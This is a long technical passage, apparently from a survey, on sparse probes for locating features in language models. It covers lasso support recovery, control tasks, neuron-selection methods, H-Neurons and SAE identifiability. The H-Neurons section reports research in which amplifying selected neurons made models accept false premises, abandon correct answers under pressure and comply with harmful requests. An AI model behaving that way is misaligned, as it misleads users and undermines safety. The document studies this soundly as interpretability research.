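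The argument extends to any true set S. Let s be the signs of the true coefficients. If the lasso selects exactly S with the right signs from noiseless data, the residual must be λX_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹s. For every feature j outside S, the KKT conditions then require |XⱼᵀX_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹s| to be at most 1. Zhao and Yu call the strict version,

|XⱼᵀX_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹s| < 1 for every j outside S,

the irrepresentable condition. To compute the left side for one irrelevant feature, regress it on the true features, multiply each regression coefficient by the sign of that feature's true effect on y, and add up the results. For the decoy this gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. λ has cancelled out, so changing it can't help.

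Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed number of features, the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for support recovery as n grows. If the left side stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the lasso finds the right set and signs with probability approaching 1, provided λ grows faster than √n but slower than n. If the condition keeps failing as n grows, that probability does not approach 1, even if someone who already knew the right set and signs chose the best λ for each sample.

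In the decoy example with noise added, that probability is about one half. The right set appears somewhere along the path when the noise pushes the decoy's coefficient downwards, which happens in half of all samples, however many texts there are. A λ fixed in advance gives the right set in at most about 41% of samples.

By contrast, the neuron with a correlation of 0.99 passes. Only neuron 1 is in S, so the sum is 0.99, which is below 1, and with enough texts the regression will stop selecting the false neuron. More texts will not fix the error when a false neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two true features. Searching for large pairwise correlations would therefore flag the wrong case.

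Whether the lasso selects the decoy also depends on the signs of the true coefficients. If y = X₁ − X₂, the decoy's sum is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso selects exactly {1, 2} at every λ between 0 and 1. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar pair of cases with n = 1,000 and a decoy built like the earlier x₃. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the decoy first and never dropped it, but when they were −2 and 3, a suitable λ excluded it.

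### How often the condition holds

Meinshausen and Yu (2008), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, say that the condition "can easily be violated". Zhao and Yu estimated how often it holds by drawing random correlation matrices and assuming that all true coefficients were positive. The table shows the percentage of matrices that satisfied the condition for different numbers of features p and shares of features in the true set.

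| Share of features in S | p = 8 | p = 32 | p = 128 | p = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 100% | 83.1% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
| 2/8 | 72.7% | 22.3% | under 1% | 0% |
| 4/8 | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The random matrices contain fairly strong correlations, so results for activations may be better or worse. Still, the table shows that recovery is realistic only when the true set is a small part of the candidates. In a separate test with 32 features, five of them relevant, 67 of 100 random designs violated the condition. The lasso almost always found the right set somewhere along its path when the largest sum was below 0.8, and almost never when it was above 1.3.

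The condition is guaranteed to hold if every correlation between features stays below 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed proportion, where q is the number of true features. For q = 5, that means below about 0.11. Chance correlations alone exceed this limit in a typical SAE probe. If 16,000 latents were independent, the largest sample correlation between one of five true latents and any other would still be about 0.14 over 1,000 texts. The lasso may still recover the right set, because chance correlations of different signs tend to cancel when summed.

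Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives a more useful calculation for this case. When the entries of X are independent standard normal draws and q of the p features are relevant, the number of rows that separates failure from success is about

2q log(p − q) + q + 1,

with a natural logarithm. In the limit of large problems, the lasso recovers the right set with probability approaching 1 above this threshold and approaching 0 below it. In Wainwright's simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted point. The result is for growing q, so small cases are only indicative, but for 16,000 candidates it gives about 103 texts for five relevant features and about 1,020 for fifty. The 1,024 texts that Kantamneni and colleagues used at most would thus be just enough for about fifty relevant latents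 under ideal conditions. With a million candidates they would be enough for about 35.

Real activations are correlated, which raises the requirement. Wainwright's guarantee for correlated normal features requires the irrepresentable sums to stay below 1 by a margin for every combination of signs. The number of texts he proves sufficient grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin quadruples that number. The smallest true coefficient must also be large enough that noise and the shrinkage from λ don't reduce its estimate to zero.

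Zeros in the matrix are less of an obstacle. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) proves that the same threshold holds when most entries of a random normal matrix are set to zero at random, even if the fraction of nonzero entries slowly approaches zero. SAE latents are also mostly zero, but they fire at very different rates and often fire together, which the paper's random-matrix model excludes.

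### Remedies for the decoy

Ordinary stability selection doesn't remove the decoy, because at a λ between 0.7 and 1.2 the lasso selects only the decoy in nearly every half-sample. The elastic net doesn't remove it either. If only X₁ and X₂ had nonzero coefficients, say b each, the decoy's inner product with the residual would be 1.2(λ + λ₂b), which exceeds λ by more than the lasso's 1.2λ does.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also propose a randomised lasso, which randomly changes each feature's penalty in every run. They prove that stability selection with this method can recover the right set even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Suppose that, in the decoy example, each run multiplies each feature's penalty by 1 or 5 with equal chance, and call the multipliers w₁, w₂ and w₃. The lasso can leave out the decoy whenever 0.6(w₁ + w₂) is at most w₃, which happens in three of the eight combinations.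 At a small λ, every run selects X₁ and X₂, but only 62.5% of runs select the decoy, and no larger λ raises that percentage. A cutoff of 0.9 therefore returns exactly {1, 2}. In the gene experiment, the randomised version ranked all six intact genes above every permuted one.

Discarding small coefficients works here too, if λ is low. At λ = 0.1 the coefficients are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, and keeping the two largest gives the right set. This holds for any λ below about 0.47. Above that, the decoy has the largest coefficient, so this method keeps it.

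A k-sparse probe fitted by exhaustive search does not shrink its coefficients, so there is no shrinkage for a decoy to compensate for. The probe selects {1, 2} when k = 2, because only that pair reproduces y exactly. When k = 1, it selects the decoy, which alone explains 72% of the variation in y, compared with 50% for either X₁ or X₂. Zhao and Yu note that methods that compare all subsets and choose the size by a suitable criterion are always consistent where the search is feasible.

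### Why the condition cannot be checked

The irrepresentable condition depends on the true set S and the signs of its coefficients, which the researcher is trying to find. Checking the condition on the selected set instead can give false reassurance. In the decoy example, the selected set is wrong but passes this check at every λ that selects anything. For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the selected set is {3}, and regressing X₁ or X₂ on X₃ gives a coefficient of 0.6, which is below 1. For λ below 0.7, the selected set contains all three columns, so there are no columns outside it to test.

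The alternative is to require the condition for every set that might be the true one. For five relevant latents among 16,000, there are about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ such sets, which is too many to check. Testing every combination of signs adds little work, since it only requires summing the absolute values of the regression coefficients. The limit on pairwise correlations is easy to compute and avoids the search, but wide activation matrices will usually fail it, and failing it does not show whether recovery fails too.

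A researcher can use the condition to test a proposed set of French latents and their signs. It shows whether the lasso would find that set, given enough texts, if that set had generated the label. Satisfying the condition doesn't establish that the set did generate the label. If the condition fails, the lasso's choice of other latents is not evidence against the proposed set.

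## The case for sparse probes as a way to locate features

Gurnee and colleagues look for the neurons from which a property is easiest to read. This task differs from support recovery, which nobody can check for a real label such as "French". They argue that researchers learn more about those neurons from a probe's success when the probe may use only a few. If a probe can recognise French from one neuron among thousands, that neuron is probably related to French, but no such conclusion follows about any particular neuron if the probe uses them all.

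### What a small budget limits

A dense probe is a linear classifier that may use every neuron in a layer. It can detect French text by adding up many activations that are each only weakly related to French, even if the network never computes that sum. Its success then shows that the layer contains the information, but not where. A probe limited to one or three neurons is much less able to construct a property that the network doesn't compute.

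Restricting a probe to a few neurons also limits how much it can memorise. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 texts by tossing a coin. Each layer of the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 2,048 neurons, which is enough for a dense probe to fit the random labels perfectly. If the neurons were independent, the best single neuron would explain only about 1% of the variation in the labels, and the best eight together about 8%.

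A test on new texts would expose this kind of memorisation in either probe. But probes can also memorise in a way that carries over to new texts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed this with part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Most words in the test set also occur in the training set, so the probe can use the remembered tags on the test set too.

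Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They trained probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered its real-task accuracy by 0.2 points, which supports the idea that probes with less capacity give better evidence.

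A control task must assign its random labels to something that recurs, such as the word. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task more loosely, as random labels for inputs. If each text had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new texts better than chance, and every accurate probe would look selective.

Hewitt and Liang did not apply their control-task test to k-sparse probes. Such a probe would probably pass, because a few neurons can't encode arbitrary tags for thousands of words. Passing would confirm that the probe has little capacity, but the neurons it uses could still respond to something other than the labeled property.

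### Properties that an untrained network also reveals

Hewitt and Liang also ran their linear probe on a network with random weights, which took ELMo's trained word vectors as its input.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

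The untrained network scores within a point of the trained one because a word's identity largely determines its part of speech, and random weights preserve much of that identity. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that trained and untrained networks gave nearly the same accuracy, but that the trained ones were clearly more accurate when the probe had fewer training examples.

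Detecting French text raises the same problem, because French and English texts contain such different words that some neuron in an untrained layer would probably have a different average activation on each. Gurnee and colleagues compare their selected neurons with random neurons and random directions in the same trained network. These baselines test whether the selected neurons stand out within that network, but only a comparison with an untrained network can test whether training made them informative.

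Probes on ELMo's second layer are more selective than probes on the untrained network, although their accuracies are almost equal. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to a different use of selectivity, which is to rank probes. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot encode the answers when labels are random. A representation that encodes word identity already contains the information the control task requires, so the probe is not necessarily responsible for a high control score.

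A control can instead target a known confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to success. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control. The average gap in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. A researcher probing for French could similarly shuffle the language labels among texts on the same topic. This method works only for confounders that the researcher has thought of and recorded.

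### Choosing the neurons

Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in ten groups, including natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. They used seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, feature and layer, they compared several ways of choosing k neurons, then trained a logistic regression on the chosen ones.

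The simplest method ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activations on positive and negative examples. It scores each neuron separately, so it can choose several that carry the same information. Adaptive thresholding considers neurons together. It starts from a probe with many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, refits, and repeats, keeping fewer neurons each time. The refits use an elastic-net penalty, so two neurons with nearly identical activations share the weight in the early rounds, and both may be dropped even if either would have been kept without the other.

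Optimal sparse probing searches over whole subsets. For a subset S, let c(S) be the lowest training loss that a probe restricted to S can reach, using the loss of a support vector machine with a squared penalty on the coefficients. If S is represented by a vector of zeros and ones, c extends to a convex function of that vector, so a tangent plane at one subset gives a lower bound on the loss of every other subset. The algorithm evaluates c at a subset, adds the tangent plane there (the "cutting plane"), and moves to the subset where the bound from all the planes so far is lowest. It stops when that bound reaches the lowest loss it has found.

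The table shows F1 scores on held-out data, averaged over models and features and taken at the best layer. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe finds).

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
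| Largest coefficients in an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Eight random neurons score 0.755, so a good score alone does not show that the neurons are well chosen. The best method beats random neurons by 0.26 with one neuron and by 0.15 with eight, which is a reason to limit probes to very few neurons.

The exact search does no better than the mean difference at k = 1, and the L1 ranking slightly beats it at k = 8. This can happen because the exact search guarantees only the lowest training loss, and only within a smaller pool of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues kept the top 1,024 neurons by mean difference for most methods but only the top 50 for the exact search. With k = 3 in a layer of 2,048 neurons, a proof of optimality then covers 19,600 of about 1.4 billion possible subsets. For larger k, the search often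 reached its 60-second limit before proving that its subset was optimal.

### An optimal subset need not be the only one

When the search does finish with a subset S*, it has proved that

c(S) ≥ c(S*) for every S with at most k neurons.

S* is the unique optimum only if the inequality is strict for every other S. The proof does not establish this, because the algorithm stops once it has ruled out any better S, without checking whether another is equally good.

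The squared penalty makes the coefficients unique for a given subset, but two subsets can still reach the same loss. The earlier tie between {1, 2} and {3, 4} among the French latents persists under any loss that treats all texts alike, because swapping the Canadian speech with the European novel turns one pair's columns into the other's and leaves the labels unchanged. Without the penalty there would be many more ties, because every subset that separates the two classes can bring the support vector machine's loss to zero with large enough coefficients.

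A researcher can test whether S* is unique with k more searches, excluding just one member of S* each time. These searches are enough because any other subset of k neurons must lack at least one member of S*. If every search ends with a higher loss, S* is the only optimum among the candidates, and the smallest increase is its margin over the next-best subset. Exact ties are unlikely when neuron activations are smooth, so the margin is the more useful result. A small margin means that a second set of neurons would have served almost as well.

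### Compound words and shared neurons

"Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" apart, so a language model has to recognise the pair. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such compounds. For each, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. They found many individual neurons that almost perfectly separated the passages ending in a compound from the others.

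On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70M model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The probe's negative examples contained none of these other phrases, so the probe was not at fault, but anyone who looked only at its F1 score would have described the neuron wrongly.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose sum was higher on "social security" than on almost any other combination of tokens in the wider corpus. Each neuron fires on many phrases, but the phrases mostly differ from neuron to neuron. They interpret this as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of shared neurons. Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at a given token, so they never interfere with each other at the same position.

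Shi and colleagues point out that neurons also respond to several features when a network stores the features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, even if there are no more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by comparing individual neurons with random combinations of neurons. The best individual neurons predicted the compounds better than the best random combinations did, so the neurons matter as units. The claim that there are more phrases than neurons is a plausibility argument, based on the enormous number of phrases and names that models handle.

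Composition is harder to rule out. If one neuron predicts a property poorly and several predict it well, the property may be in superposition, or it may be made up of simpler properties that each have their own neuron. For example, a layer might have separate neurons for baseball players, footballers and other kinds of athlete, and a probe for "athlete" would need all of them. A researcher can check for this, because only one of the neurons should fire for any given athlete. The French latents for speeches and novels would show the same pattern.

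The check fails when the property is an intersection of other properties. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that track a person's gender and whether the person is alive. A model could represent "living female footballer" with three such neurons firing together or with three neurons in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues leave combinations that span several layers to future work.

### Context neurons and their ablation

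The clearest evidence for single-neuron features comes from properties of a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament's proceedings and found neurons that separated French from eight other languages. They then recorded activations token by token, which ruled out the possibility that a neuron fired only on French nouns. A neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

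Gurnee and colleagues also tested how these neurons affect the model's output. They fixed one French neuron in each model at zero for every token and measured the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token. In the 70M model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other text barely changed. In the 6.9B model, the increase on French text was 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a smaller effect is unsurprising. Neither result shows that the neuron was the only one for French, because removing another might have raised the loss by the same amount.

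Ablations did not confirm that the model relies on every neuron the probes found. Gurnee and colleagues located neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive, then ablated them one at a time while the model answered questions about these facts. The answers hardly got worse. Gurnee and colleagues suggest either that the model had computed the fact earlier and these neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons carry the same information.

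Redundancy also causes the search to miss neurons, because a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set leaves out a second neuron that repeats the first. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend iterative pruning, in which the researcher removes the selected neurons, fits the probe again, and repeats. With the four French latents and k = 2, the probe selects {3, 4} once {1, 2} is removed. But suppose neuron A predicts French equally well together with B or with C. If the probe selects A and B and the researcher removes both, C appears useless because A is no longer there to combine with it. Removing one neuron at a time, as in the test for uniqueness, avoids this.

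Pruning may also have no clear stopping point, leaving the researcher to decide when the remaining neurons are no longer relevant. In the compound-word data, one to five neurons usually stood out, but all of the top fifty still had high F1 scores.

Correlated labels affect even the strongest-looking cases. In a probe for "politician", a neuron for people in general will score well if the negative examples are random words, and a neuron for anything political will score well if they are other people's names. Gurnee and colleagues note that their parliamentary texts share a style and range of topics, so their language probes might have detected one of these instead. Another neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but by raw count fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. Neurons that seemed to pick out athletes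 in particular sports turned out to respond to the sports in general, except for the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

Gurnee and colleagues describe their results as compelling but not always conclusive, and say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. For example, the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages. Their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023.

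### H-Neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that distinguished true statements from false ones and found none. Their probes kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons and reached 90% accuracy. Even then, the researchers suspected that the probe was detecting unexpected words rather than falsehood.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied a related property with larger models and got a much sparser answer. They asked six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron j and token t they computed

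‖contribution of neuron j to the layer's output at t‖ / ‖the layer's whole output at t‖

and averaged this over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over the other tokens. An L1-penalised logistic regression then had to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else. Including the other tokens and the correct answers as negatives discourages the selection of neurons that fire on any factual claim. (The printed formula for the labels marks correct answers as positive, but the surrounding text and the later steps require the reverse.)

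The neurons with positive coefficients are called "H-Neurons", for hallucination. They make up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every 1,000 neurons, which is about 35 neurons in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. On new trivia questions, classifiers built on H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on equally many random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, one Llama model's H-Neurons scored 43.1% and its random neurons 50.6%, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that H-Neurons did better in every setting.

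To test whether the H-Neurons influence behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally, though not always steadily, made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers under pressure and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one result of it. If that is right, the label used to select the neurons only correlates with what they do.

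Gao and colleagues selected the H-Neurons partly by intervention. They chose λ to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on trivia questions with the H-Neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that can be suppressed without much harm, so good trivia performance after suppression is partly a result of the selection. They did not use the compliance tests to choose λ.

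### A re-test of the selected set

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, with three sets of questions. They labelled whole responses and kept λ at 1 instead of tuning it, so they may not have selected the same neurons as Gao and colleagues. The probes used between two and nine of 348,160 neurons and reached AUROCs from 0.61 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones, where 0.5 is chance.

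The evidence from interventions was weaker. On trivia questions, suppressing nine selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop compared with no intervention. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop, but the significance test did not include this control. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. In MedGemma, suppression and doubling both lowered accuracy on biomedical questions too. A general disturbance to the model could produce this pattern, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for a loss of general ability.

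They then tested how far the selection depends on the sample by refitting the probe on resampled data and comparing the selected sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set. The averages for Gemma were 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45 on the three sets of questions. A value of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share about six. They also ranked neurons using a squared penalty, and at most a quarter of the L1 selection appeared among the same number of top neurons. A squared penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons, so some disagreement is expected even if the L1 selection is sound.

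Cavus and colleagues attribute the instability to correlation. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set. That threshold alone is weak evidence, because in the earlier two-neuron example, with the same signal strength and 1,000 examples, the lasso would almost never confuse neurons with a correlation of 0.7. At 0.973, the highest correlation they report, it would confuse them about 3% of the time. Weaker signals and thousands of competing neurons make confusion more likely, but the resampling is better evidence. It concerns near-ties between samples and does not show that any single fit had more than one exact solution.

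The selected neurons also changed with the questions. Those selected for web questions and for biomedical questions did not overlap, yet the probe trained on web questions reached an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical ones. Different neurons evidently carry much of the same information, so a probe's success with a few neurons does not establish that the property is located only in those neurons. However, one neuron in layer 16 was selected for trivia and biomedical questions in Gemma and for biomedical questions in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for future work but have not ablated it on its own.

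## Whether the candidate features are themselves well defined

When Cavus and colleagues refitted their probe on resampled data, the columns of X stayed the same, because a model's neurons don't change between fits. If the columns are SAE latents instead, retraining the SAE produces a new set, and a latent that the first probe selected may have no counterpart in it.

### One feature or two, depending on the axes

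Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and the label is y = h₁. A probe needs one feature to predict it. Now describe the same activations using axes turned by 45 degrees:

g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, g₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

In these coordinates the label is y = (g₁ − g₂)/√2. Either coordinate alone explains half of the variation in the label, so an exact fit now needs two coordinates instead of one, even though the activations contain the same information. The L1 norm of the exact fit rises from 1 to 1.41, while the sum of its squared coefficients stays at 1. A dense probe with a squared penalty therefore makes the same predictions in either set of axes, but a sparse probe generally doesn't.

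The effect grows with the number of dimensions. If a label depends on one random direction in a space with 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the best single coordinate typically explains only about 1.5% of the label's variation.

A sparse probe's result therefore means little unless something makes the axes special. In an MLP layer, which computes W_out σ(W_in x), the nonlinear function σ makes the neuron axes special because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if σ is ReLU and two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, their outputs are (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45°, the inputs are 0 and −1.41, ReLU turns both into zero, and rotating back gives (0, 0). The rotation has changed what the layer computes, and in general no adjustment of W_in and W_out can undo this. Reordering the neurons leaves the computation unchanged, as does rescaling them when σ is ReLU, but neither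 operation mixes neurons.

The architecture gives the residual stream no such axes. The stream is a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to through linear maps. Suppose someone rotates the vector x to Rx, replaces each matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ, and replaces each matrix V that writes to it with RV. Since WRᵀRx = Wx, every neuron and every output of the model keeps the same value. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because rotation preserves the vector's length and the neighbouring matrices can absorb the remaining linear steps. A sparse probe on raw residual-stream coordinates therefore selects from an arbitrary list, although training may still favour certain axes, since common optimisers such as Adam adjust each coordinate separately.

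A preferred basis makes it possible for single neurons to represent single concepts, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study an idealised classifier whose inputs come from hidden variables z. The probability of each label depends on a linear map W\*z, and the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as the rank of W\*. They prove that a network that minimises the loss represents the variables as Az, plus a component that doesn't affect the output. The matrix A can mix the variables in any way that the final layer can reverse. With fewer neurons, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

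They then prove that further conditions force each neuron to represent exactly one variable. There must be as many neurons as variables, and both the activations and the variables must be non-negative. Among the optimal solutions, the network must also have the one with the lowest average squared activation at a fixed variance. A small example shows how these conditions exclude mixtures. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1. The rotated coordinate (z₂ − z₁)/√2 is negative half of the time, which violates non-negativity. The mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is never negative and has the same variance as z₁, but its mean square is 3, compared with 2 for z₁ alone.

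The theorem applies only to the layer that feeds the final linear readout, and it assumes that training reaches the global optimum. Zhou and Klindt report that alignment in simulations persisted under moderate violations of several assumptions but became much worse when the variables could be negative. They consider the largest gap between their theory and real data to be the assumption that a true sparse set of generating variables exists.

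### When a sparse dictionary is unique

SAEs replace the given axes with learned ones. Let D be the SAE's decoder matrix, with one column per latent, and ignore the bias. An activation vector is then h = Dz, where at most k entries of the code z are nonzero. (Here k limits the latents active on one input, not the features a probe may use.)

If D is fixed, the code is unique when every 2k columns of D are linearly independent. If z and z′ both give h, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it must be zero.

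Low coherence guarantees this independence. The coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns of length one. Suppose a weighted sum of 2k columns is zero, and take its inner product with the column that has the largest weight, c. The other columns contribute at most (2k − 1)μ|c| in total, which must cancel |c|. That is impossible if (2k − 1)μ < 1, so codes are unique whenever

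k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

Realistic SAEs don't meet this condition. With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions and 40 active at a time, the coherence μ would have to be below 0.0127, but the lowest possible coherence for that many directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.0325. Even at that minimum, the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to 15 active latents.

Linear independence itself is much easier to achieve. If the directions have a continuous distribution, any 768 of them are independent with probability one, and exact codes are unique for k up to 384. As with general position for the lasso, however, this excludes only exact ties. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so researchers need a margin, which the restricted isometry property (RIP) supplies. It requires that

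(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries and some δ below 1. If two codes each reconstruct h with an error of at most ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

All of this assumes that D is known. If D has to be learned, the data must also make it possible to tell the latents apart. When two latents always fire together, the data determine only the plane they span, and a rotated pair of directions in that plane may fit equally well.

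Zhou and Klindt use the independence condition to explain why SAEs can recover interpretable variables. They assume that labels depend on sparse variables z only through A\*z, and that any 2k columns of A\* are linearly independent. An optimal network's A then sends the same combinations of variables to zero as A\* does, so it also satisfies the condition. This makes z the only k-sparse code consistent with the activations. The theorem guarantees a unique code once A is known, but an SAE also has to find A. In their simulations, a lasso fitted with access to the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without that access reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

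### SAEs trained with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed, the number that initialises a network's random weights. Since latents have no natural order, an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximise the average cosine similarity (the inner product of two unit-length directions). Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether paired by encoder or decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

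By this measure, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, but it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so even shared latents need not be interchangeable.

More training runs provided matches for only some of the remaining latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had an average similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A French latent that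 a probe selects from one SAE could also be missing from the next.

The overlap depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations. Earlier studies found over 90% of latents shared between L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries.

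Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that it used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that this explains some of the similarity other researchers found between SAEs on adjacent layers. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope for their main results, so if probes on several of those SAEs select similar latents, the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

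Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the SAE's training objective, which is nonconvex and has many local optima. Unlike two lasso solutions, two trained SAEs can have different errors, and averaging their weights generally gives a poor SAE.

### An SAE designed to be identifiable

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. This definition needs no ground truth because it compares SAEs only with one another.

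Two encoders can share a dictionary and still activate different latents for the same point. If the dictionary contains both the h axes and the g axes from the earlier example, one encoder can represent every point with the h axes and another with the g axes, and their reconstructions will be identical. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs learn them. The dictionary in their proof is highly artificial, with every direction confined to a subspace of only k dimensions.

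Their positive result gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree:

- The RIP holds for every set of latents formed by combining the active latents of two inputs. This relaxes the usual requirement, which covers all possible combinations.
- For every latent, some two inputs share that latent and no other. Any two latents also appear on some pair of inputs with no active latents in common.
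- Codes with the same active latents vary in all k dimensions.
- Both SAEs reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε, which must be small, and their codes are the best least-squares fit for the latents that are active.
- The activations are bounded.

Under these conditions, the differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes approach zero as ε does.

The second condition excludes hierarchies of features. Suppose one latent fires on all French text and another only on French verb endings. Every input that activates the verb-ending latent also activates the general French latent, so no two inputs share only the verb-ending latent. The French features described earlier, some general and some specific, could easily have this structure.

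Current SAEs also reconstruct too poorly for the theorem to apply. With 40 active latents and activations of length one, the theorem requires an error below about 0.007 on every input, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.4.

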